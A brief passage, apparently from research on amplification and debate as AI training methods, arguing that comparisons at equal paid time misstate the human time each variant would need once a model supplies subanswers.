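Comparing the variants at equal paid time is also a poor guide to how much human time each would need in training. Once a model supplies the subanswers and plays the experts, a person would need only five minutes to write or judge an answer in either variant of amplification, and ten minutes to judge a debate.
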